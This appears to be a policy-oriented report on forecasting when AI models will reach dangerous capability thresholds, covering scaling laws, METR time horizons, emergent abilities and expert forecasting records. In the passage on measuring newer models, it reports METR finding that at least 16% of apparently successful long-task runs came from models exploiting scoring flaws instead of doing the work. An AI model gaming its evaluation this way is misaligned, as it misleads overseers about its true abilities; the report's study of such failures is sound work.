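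The error grows because the curve gets steeper as the score approaches 50%. A small change in loss changes the score by k × S × (1 − S) times as much, where S is the score and k sets the steepness of the curve. When the score is 50%, an error of 0.01 in the loss moves it by 10 percentage points, but when the score is 2%, the same error moves it by less than one. Forecasts are therefore least precise where ability is changing fastest, and a capability threshold is likely to lie in that range. The value of k is also uncertain, because the largest of the small models would solve only about two tasks on a test of 100, and a single lucky success would raise its score by half.

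The curve can also shift from one model to the next. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if their pretraining data are the same. A developer that adds more computer code to the data breaks that condition. Reinforcement learning shifts the curve too, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed. Kaplan considers loss a good predictor of a model's abilities after pretraining, but a forecast of the finished model also needs an estimate of what later training will add.

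### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI described a test of both steps in its GPT-4 technical report (2023). It fitted the power law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, it accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered these predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

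The task that OpenAI could not predict was Hindsight Neglect. In this test, a model reads about a bet, its odds and its outcome, and must judge whether making the bet was sensible. The right answer depends on the odds, but larger models had increasingly judged by the outcome. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it answered almost every question correctly. A better estimate of L∞ would not have corrected this prediction, because the trend reversed.

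The HumanEval result is encouraging for early triggers because OpenAI made the prediction using small, cheap models before the large one existed. But the prediction covered problems that smaller models could already solve some of the time. Many dangerous abilities will be more like the 15 problems that OpenAI left out, because small models will have few or no successes to extrapolate from.

### How often the fits fail

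Later research suggests that HumanEval was a favourable case. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data on downstream tasks, which are the tasks people want a model to perform, as opposed to predicting text. As few as 39% of the tasks scaled reliably, according to the summary in Lourie's 2026 paper. On others, performance jumped, got worse with scale, or fell before rising again. Choosing a different metric can smooth out some of these irregularities, but not all.

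That percentage does not apply directly to tests of dangerous abilities, which may scale better or worse than the tasks in the review. Still, it means a regulator cannot assume a new test will scale smoothly. To find out whether it does, the regulator would need results from models of several sizes, including some large enough to succeed.

The first step can fail too, as the 2026 experiments show. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The outcome depended mostly on tuning, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one, but it extrapolated weakly. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate law.

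Small models need more careful tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes all its models equally little, the smallest ones will tend to end up furthest from their best possible loss. The fitted curve is then too steep, so the forecast overestimates the large model's performance and gives regulators more false alarms. Anyone reviewing a developer's forecast should ask how many settings it tried at each size.

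Lourie and colleagues are more hopeful than these failures might suggest. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so university laboratories could do this research without a frontier developer's budget. But they find that small errors still compound when researchers extrapolate the loss. They put more weight on qualitative conclusions, such as which of two model designs will work better at larger sizes, whereas a capability threshold requires a numerical prediction.

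### Using existing models in place of new training runs

Regulators usually cannot train a series of models, and a developer may not want to share its own. Observational scaling laws avoid this problem by using models that have already been released. Researchers collect test scores for many of these models, estimate the compute used to train each one and fit a curve across them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto set out this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They reduced the scores on many tests to a few underlying factors and let each family of models convert compute into those factors at its own rate, because some developers use compute more efficiently than others.

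*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, once they have finished all later training. This is closer to the question a regulator would ask. The study uses about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, for models released between 2022 and 2026. The results cover six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects such as science, general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

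For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve relating models' scores to the logarithm of their pretraining compute. The fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so about 98% of models lie beneath the curve, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores. This suits a safety regulator, who needs to know how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could perform after the best later training. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give scores of 83% for following instructions, 54% for difficult mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science.

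To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. With a two-point shortfall, 4% of new models would exceed the limit instead of 2%. This measure does not account for how far above the curve models score.

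The error averaged 2.2 percentage points across all the benchmarks. A flat line that ignored compute had an error of 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped, but not enormously. Zhang and colleagues also tested each curve only within the range of compute it already covered. Their results therefore support forecasts about upcoming models of familiar size much better than forecasts about a model larger than any before it, which is the case that matters most for the EU's stricter class.

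Mathematics was the main exception. Later models kept exceeding the curve because developers found ways to get higher scores from the same pretraining compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the score that a model with 13 billion parameters could attain in difficult mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. The ceiling for knowledge was not permanent, even though it held steady from one period to the next in the main analysis.

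Software attacks probably follow the same pattern as mathematics, because reinforcement learning is most effective when a program can check success, and a program can check whether an attack worked. If so, a limit estimated from this year's models would be too low for next year's. Dangerous abilities that depend mainly on stored knowledge may follow compute more closely.

A regulator could deal with a moving ceiling by refitting the curve every few months. Zhang and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing which models to test that recovers nearly the same curves at about 20% of the full testing cost, and at as little as 5% on two benchmarks. New results above the old curve would be an early sign that training methods had improved. Because those results would come from models already released, they would help the regulator more with the next model than with the one that scored above the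 curve.

### Trends over time

Other forecasts extrapolate performance by date rather than by compute. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

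Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates this. Human testers first attempt the tasks to establish how long each one takes. Each model then attempts every task around eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Plotted against release dates, the horizons have grown roughly exponentially:

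H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, at about 12 hours.

Suppose a regulator wants to act before models reach a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. Growing from 12 hours to 40 takes about 1.7 doublings, or 224 days at the central estimate and about 181 to 274 days across the confidence interval. A three-month uncertainty would be tolerable for scheduling a review but is large compared with the eight months of lead time in the running example.

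The interval also leaves out some sources of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were wrong by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 129 days per doubling, that would move the date of the 40-hour threshold by about five months. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the date on which a model will pass a particular threshold.

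A constant doubling time can also mislead because longer tasks are not always much harder for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult 228 tasks are for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. In its estimates, difficulty hardly increases between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models could pass quickly through the two-to-30-minute range even if their underlying rate of improvement stayed the same, and a forecaster could mistake this for a faster trend.

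The trend has also changed. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That shortens the doubling time from roughly 230 days to 110. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that allowed for a possible speedup because there were already signs of one. Its median estimate for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, whereas the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half the estimated 24 hours. At 129 days per doubling, the trend would have reached 24 hours around June.

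Forecasters can check for such changes by testing several curves on data they held back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability, comparing straight-line trends with curves that steepen over time. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The method can detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

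The newest models have become hard to measure. METR's data lacked time horizons for several 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When METR reviewed apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trigger based on time horizons would thus depend on estimated human times and a small number of very long tasks, where regulators would most want precision.

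### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Trends in loss can also change abruptly. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the losses of the company's base models, which are its models after pretraining alone. It proposes comparing developers by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In METR's analysis of these data, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines and dated the start of a sevenfold acceleration to February 2026, where the lines meet.

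The old trend would have lowered the loss by about 0.017 in nine months, but the new one lowered it by about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Suppose a model in February scored 10% on a test of writing software attacks, and the curve relating loss to score was as steep as in the earlier example. A forecast based on the old trend would put the score at 18% in November, but the new trend would put it at 92%. The steepness is hypothetical and OpenAI's loss is on a different scale, but the example shows how a forecast based on years of consistent data could fail within months.

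The power law for compute does not predict such a break. If compute grows fourfold a year and b is 0.15, a removable loss of 0.10 falls by 0.019 in the first year and 0.015 in the second. Steady growth in compute should therefore reduce the loss by gradually smaller amounts each year. For the loss to fall faster, compute must grow faster or training methods must improve, and the formula predicts neither.

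A regulator's expectations should depend on why the break occurred. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so that two years of research and unused compute took effect at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little although almost three years separate them, which fits this account. If gw is right, losses should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

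AI may also be speeding up its own development. A METR study of Anthropic, reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimates that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If something similar happened at OpenAI, the faster trend could continue or steepen. The two explanations can both be partly true, and they cannot be separated using the published losses. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would at least show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

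Part of the break could be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the measured loss, though this change came well before 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the break.

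Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR published in a preliminary note on 5 December. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, so a better base model does not necessarily score proportionally higher. Because the measures disagree, a regulatory trigger based on loss would have fired in 2026, while one based on a general capability index might not have.

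### From an average score to one dangerous ability

The most successful forecasts concern averages over many tasks. An average is easier to predict because unexpected gains on some tasks offset unexpected losses on others, but this also makes it a poor guide to any single ability. If a model's average on 100 tasks rises from 40% to 50%, it may have improved by ten percentage points on every task, or gone from never solving ten of the tasks to always solving them. One of those ten could be writing a working attack on a power grid's software. A proposal to classify models in the EU by a benchmark index would have the same problem.

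In Zhang and colleagues' data, three underlying factors account for about 95% of the variation in benchmark scores, but only the first, a general factor, rises clearly with pretraining compute. An ability that depends mostly on that factor should be fairly predictable. A good forecast of average performance could still miss an ability that depends more on the other two factors or on training for one particular skill.

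Progress also differs between kinds of work. In METR's November tests, staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, even though the models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers. A forecast based on coding tasks could therefore give too early a date for when a model can plan a long attack that requires judgement, but be about right for when it can find and exploit a single flaw.

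Finally, the usual forecasts use too high a success rate for some dangers. METR's headline measure uses 50%, but an attacker who can try repeatedly and check the results may need a much lower rate. A 5% chance of success per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. On the example curve with L∞ = 1.70, a model reaches a score of 50% at 3 × 10^25 FLOP but 5% at about 8 × 10^23, roughly a fortieth of the compute. If that score meant a 5% chance on each attempt at the same attack, the dangerous model would be far below the EU's compute threshold. If the ability appears abruptly, there may be little warning before a model reaches 5%.

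## Whether dangerous abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often language models gain an ability abruptly, with no trace of it in smaller models.

### Abilities that small models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples of abilities that appear only in larger models. On their graphs, performance stays close to random guessing until training compute passes some threshold, then rises well above chance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

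Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers is one example of an ability that improved abruptly as training compute grew. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until the version trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP did far better. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did substantially better.

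When a model's scores don't improve with size, experts can misjudge the reason. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute. A regulator who had accepted the developers' explanation would have wrongly ruled out this ability in larger models of the same design.

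Wei and colleagues recognised that better data can lower these thresholds and that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the models' loss on the correct answers improved even at sizes where their scores stayed near random. But the researchers could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

### All-or-nothing scoring

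*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a metric gives credit for an answer only if all L of its tokens are correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p^L. As models grow, p can rise smoothly while p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

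The same calculation applies to a software attack with 20 steps, if a mistake at any step ruins it.

| Reliability per step | Average score if testers check each step separately | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 out of 20 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 out of 20 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 out of 20 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 out of 20 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 out of 20 | 82% |

Between 80% and 99% reliability, the step-by-step score rises by about a quarter, while the chance of completing the attack rises about seventyfold.

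Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance jumped with model size when they accepted only a perfect answer, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits. The jump also faded under strict scoring when they added test questions, which showed that the small models were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the right text, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

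Regulators still have reason to worry about unpredictable abilities, although Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. An attack that gets through 18 of 20 steps and then fails may do no damage, so the all-or-nothing metric can be the one that tracks the harm. In the table, the danger itself rises from 1.2% to 82%, and a smoother score would not slow that rise. The danger comes earlier if a skilled attacker can do the hardest steps and needs the model only for the rest.

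The smoother score is useful for forecasting. Suppose reliability per step rose from 80% to 90% last year, which halved the failure rate. If the failure rate halves again, reliability will reach 95% and the chance of completing the attack will triple, from 12% to 36%. A regulator could calculate this before any model reached that level, but only if someone had identified the steps and could test them separately.

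The calculation also assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. If it can detect a failed step and try again once, its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, because both attempts fail only 1% of the time. The chance of completing the attack then rises from 12% to 82% without any change to the model. A developer or an attacker could add this kind of checking after release.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

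In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and math word problems, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

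On the exam questions, Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. The evidence was less clear with the Brier score, a measure of prediction error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, because it also improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found jumps on MMLU and a test of common sense when they used a probability-based measure.

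If a sudden ability appears when a model's loss falls below a threshold, developers could predict it, since they can forecast loss fairly well. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of different sizes also gained the ability to recall sequences at about the same loss. But researchers learn where the threshold is only after a model has crossed it. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models with the same training data, design and way of dividing text into tokens.

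Some tasks require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve with too few. Changing the metric cannot remove this limit. It probably matters less for frontier models, which have many layers and can write down intermediate results.

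Chance also affects whether an ability appears suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well on addition problems longer than those in training and a group that did badly. Depending on the seed, performance could improve smoothly or jump as model size increased. Developers usually train their largest model only once, so even a perfect forecast might give only a probability that the next model will have the ability.

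These results are easier to reconcile if newness, suddenness and unpredictability are separate properties. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reviews emergence across the sciences and defines it by novelty, noting that nobody has shown it must also be discontinuous or unpredictable. Water, for example, freezes abruptly but at a known temperature. A regulator can prepare for a sudden ability if someone can predict roughly when it will appear, and researchers have tried to make such predictions in two groups of experiments.

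### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning smaller models

Snell and colleagues worked with models that still guessed at random on a task. They fine-tuned these models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and found that fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss. Weaker models could therefore show the ability early, and more examples brought it forward further. They described the shift with a formula:

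E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E(D) is the pretraining loss at which models begin to succeed after fine-tuning on D examples, and the researchers fit the constants k, α and C to the data. To forecast when models will succeed without fine-tuning, they reduce D to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints (versions saved during training) of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

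| Test | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the largest model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times |

This is far less than the thousandfold range over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming results, but smaller models could already solve some of those problems. One GSM8K forecast also failed, probably because of noise, even though an earlier one had succeeded.

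The standard for success was fairly loose, as another forecast by Snell and colleagues shows. It concerned LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, and a difficult programming test that even the 70-billion-parameter version almost always failed. They predicted that the ability would appear after the loss fell by another 0.15, at about 325 billion parameters. On that scale, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a model two to three times as large, so a forecast could count as successful and still be off by much of the advance warning it was meant to give. The prediction can't be tested because no larger LLaMA 2 model exists.

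In the running example, the company could fine-tune checkpoints from its main run. Suppose the ability would appear only at the end of training in June. With a 4.3-fold lead, the company could forecast it after 23% of the run, around the end of March, which is about five months before the September release. With a 1.9-fold lead, it could not forecast the ability until early May, about four months before release. Tests in June would give about three months of warning.

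To use this method to forecast a model's ability to carry out software attacks, the company would need hundreds of worked examples of attacks, and the fine-tuned models might themselves be dangerous. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for AI agents that must combine many skills, and they don't know whether it applies to distilled models. If the company plans to release its model openly, the fine-tuned results would also indicate what attackers could do by fine-tuning the model themselves.

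### Forecasting from internal precursors

A developer might also forecast an ability by looking inside the model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a sequence from earlier in the text. If the text contains "A B" and later "A", a model with this ability predicts "B". Before models develop induction, they develop a component called a previous-token head, which links each token to the one before it. Howe used this component as an early sign of induction.

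Howe trained 45 small models on an artificial language. Thirty had the same design and differed only in their random seeds. The other 15 could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repeated sequences or because they had only one layer. With these 15, Howe could measure false alarms.

In all 30 normal runs, the precursor crossed the alarm level before induction appeared. The median lead was 975 training steps, about 15% of the time the ability took to emerge. None of the blocked models set off the alarm. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs by when induction would appear just as well, but its median lead was only 50 steps. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on a wider model and a new language. The predicted intervals contained the true time in all ten runs of the wider model and nine of ten in the new language.

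The simple alarm failed when Howe designed a language in which tracking the previous token was useful on its own. All ten blocked models developed the precursor and set off the alarm. A combined alarm, which also required an early sign of induction in the model's behaviour, produced no false alarms in this language and had a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Many precursors of dangerous abilities could cause false alarms. For example, a model probably has to be good at reading code before it can be good at attacking software, but developers want models to read code well for ordinary programming. An alarm based on that skill alone would go off for almost every strong coding model.

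Across all the experiments, the properly designed alarms produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Even if those runs were representative, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. That could be acceptable for starting a review but is high for blocking a release.

The warning may also come too late to help much. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the ability's appearance, so Howe gave the alarm's timing as a proportion instead of a fixed lead. The alarm typically went off after 84% of the time the ability took to appear. If the same proportion held for the company's four-month run and the ability appeared on the last day, the alarm would give about 19 days' notice.

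Howe does not claim the method is ready for frontier models. It covers one ability in small models, and nobody knows the internal precursors of most dangerous abilities. Howe found that the precursor also appeared before the ability in three families of public models, but frontier developers usually have only one run of each large model and no blocked versions for measuring false alarms.

### The speed of progress on FrontierMath Tier 4

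FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve. The best model solved about 5% of them when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026).

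Those two figures look like a jump without the scores that Epoch AI, which runs the test, published in between. GPT-5 Pro's result is in its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Gemini 3 Pro's in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and GPT-5.4 Pro's in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Date | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
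| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

This looks more like a steep trend than a single jump. In November 2025, a straight line through the first score and Gemini 3 Pro's would have predicted 54% for September 2026. An S-shaped curve through the same two scores would have predicted 91%, which is close to the actual result. But that curve was very sensitive to the first score. If the best model at launch had solved one more problem, the curve would have predicted 79%, and if it had solved one fewer, 98%. It is also easier to choose the right curve in hindsight.

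Faults in the test made the last step look larger than it was. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, even a perfect model would have scored only about 60% on the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then mean it had solved about 62% of the sound problems, so the last step would be from 62% to 98%.

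The share of problems that any model had ever solved gave a little more warning than the record score. When GPT-5 Pro set its record of 13%, 19% of the problems had already been solved at least once by some model. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19% on its own. A regulator worried about an attacker who can make many attempts should follow this share, because it includes rare successes.

A broader measure also suggests that GPT-6 Astra was not a sudden leap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a steep trend can be as hard for a regulator to handle as a jump. Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in 14 months, and an attack benchmark could do the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%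 on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so that test cannot measure further improvement.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a harder test of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other AI systems scored zero. Scores on Tier 4 started similarly low, so a regulator should not take a score of 3% as evidence that an ability is years away.

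### Four sources of surprise

An ability can seem to appear suddenly because of the metric used, a new training method, better tools or prompting after release, or sparse testing. When the metric is the cause, testers can score the steps of a task separately and calculate from those scores the chance of completing the whole task, but the other causes require different precautions.

Sparse testing can make steady progress look abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters but none in between. An ability that grew steadily across that 26-fold gap would have looked like a jump. Short tests have a similar effect. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete 1.2% of 20-step attacks, but it would have about a 31% chance of failing all 100 attacks in a test. With 1,000 attacks, it would almost certainly succeed at least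 once. Using more questions and testing more checkpoints would remove much of this surprise, at a cost regulators can estimate in advance.

The effects of a new training method are harder to forecast, because older models provide little relevant data. Wei and colleagues reported that training models to follow instructions helped only at about 10^23 FLOP and made smaller models worse. Another group soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different design. Monitoring can also fail when the training method changes. In a separate set of Howe's experiments, the monitor that best controlled false alarms under normal training gave no useful warning after such a change. Developers know about these changes first, so a regulator could require notice of them and treat earlier forecasts as out of date.

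Tools and prompting can reveal an ability in a model that has been on the market for years. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but researchers showed only in 2022 that it could solve more problems when prompted to reason step by step. A Google system that coordinates AI agents scored 48% on the original Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, according to AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*. Two tests of the same model can also produce very different scores. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch AI's staff notes that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test on the easier FrontierMath problems, while OpenAI had announced a score of at least 25%. Epoch AI did not know how much of the difference came from extra compute, tools or repeated attempts.

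Training compute and pretraining loss stay the same when tools improve, so a regulator would have to retest released models and be able to reclassify them. This would help least with openly released models, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or add safeguards to them.

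## Forecasts by experts, developers and AI systems

Someone who knows that a developer adopted a new training method last month can take it into account when forecasting, while a curve fitted to older models does not reflect it. Regulators could therefore ask for judgmental forecasts, in which forecasters weigh all the evidence they have, including any fitted curves, and give their own estimate. The forecasters could be outside experts, developers or, as a more recent option, AI systems.

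### Asking, pooling and scoring

Forecasters need a question that will eventually have a clear answer. In the running example, a regulator could ask whether the company's new model will complete at least 40% of a particular set of software attacks by 30 September, and specify who runs the test, with which tools and how many attempts. "Will the new model be dangerous?" is too vague. Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. For a date or a score, they usually give a median and a range, such as the years by which they see a 25% and a 75% chance of the event.

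The organiser may show forecasters each other's reasoning and let them revise their answers, then pool the answers into a single forecast. Many organisers use the median because a few extreme answers barely move it.

Once the outcomes are known, the organiser can calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives three models chances of 80%, 30% and 10% of passing a test, and only the first passes. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the Brier score is about 0.05. If the third model also passes, its squared error becomes 0.81 and the score rises to 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% every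 time.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. This assumes the forecaster cares only about the score.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance do happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 30% of new models pass a test, someone who gives every model a 30% chance is well calibrated but cannot tell a regulator which models to examine. Checking calibration also requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, so a single surprise does not prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

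### The record on AI capabilities

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Four of these questions concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

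| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and superforecasters did so more. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. The four errors are not independent, because language models in general improved faster than expected. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they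 did. A regulator therefore cannot correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts always underestimate new technology.

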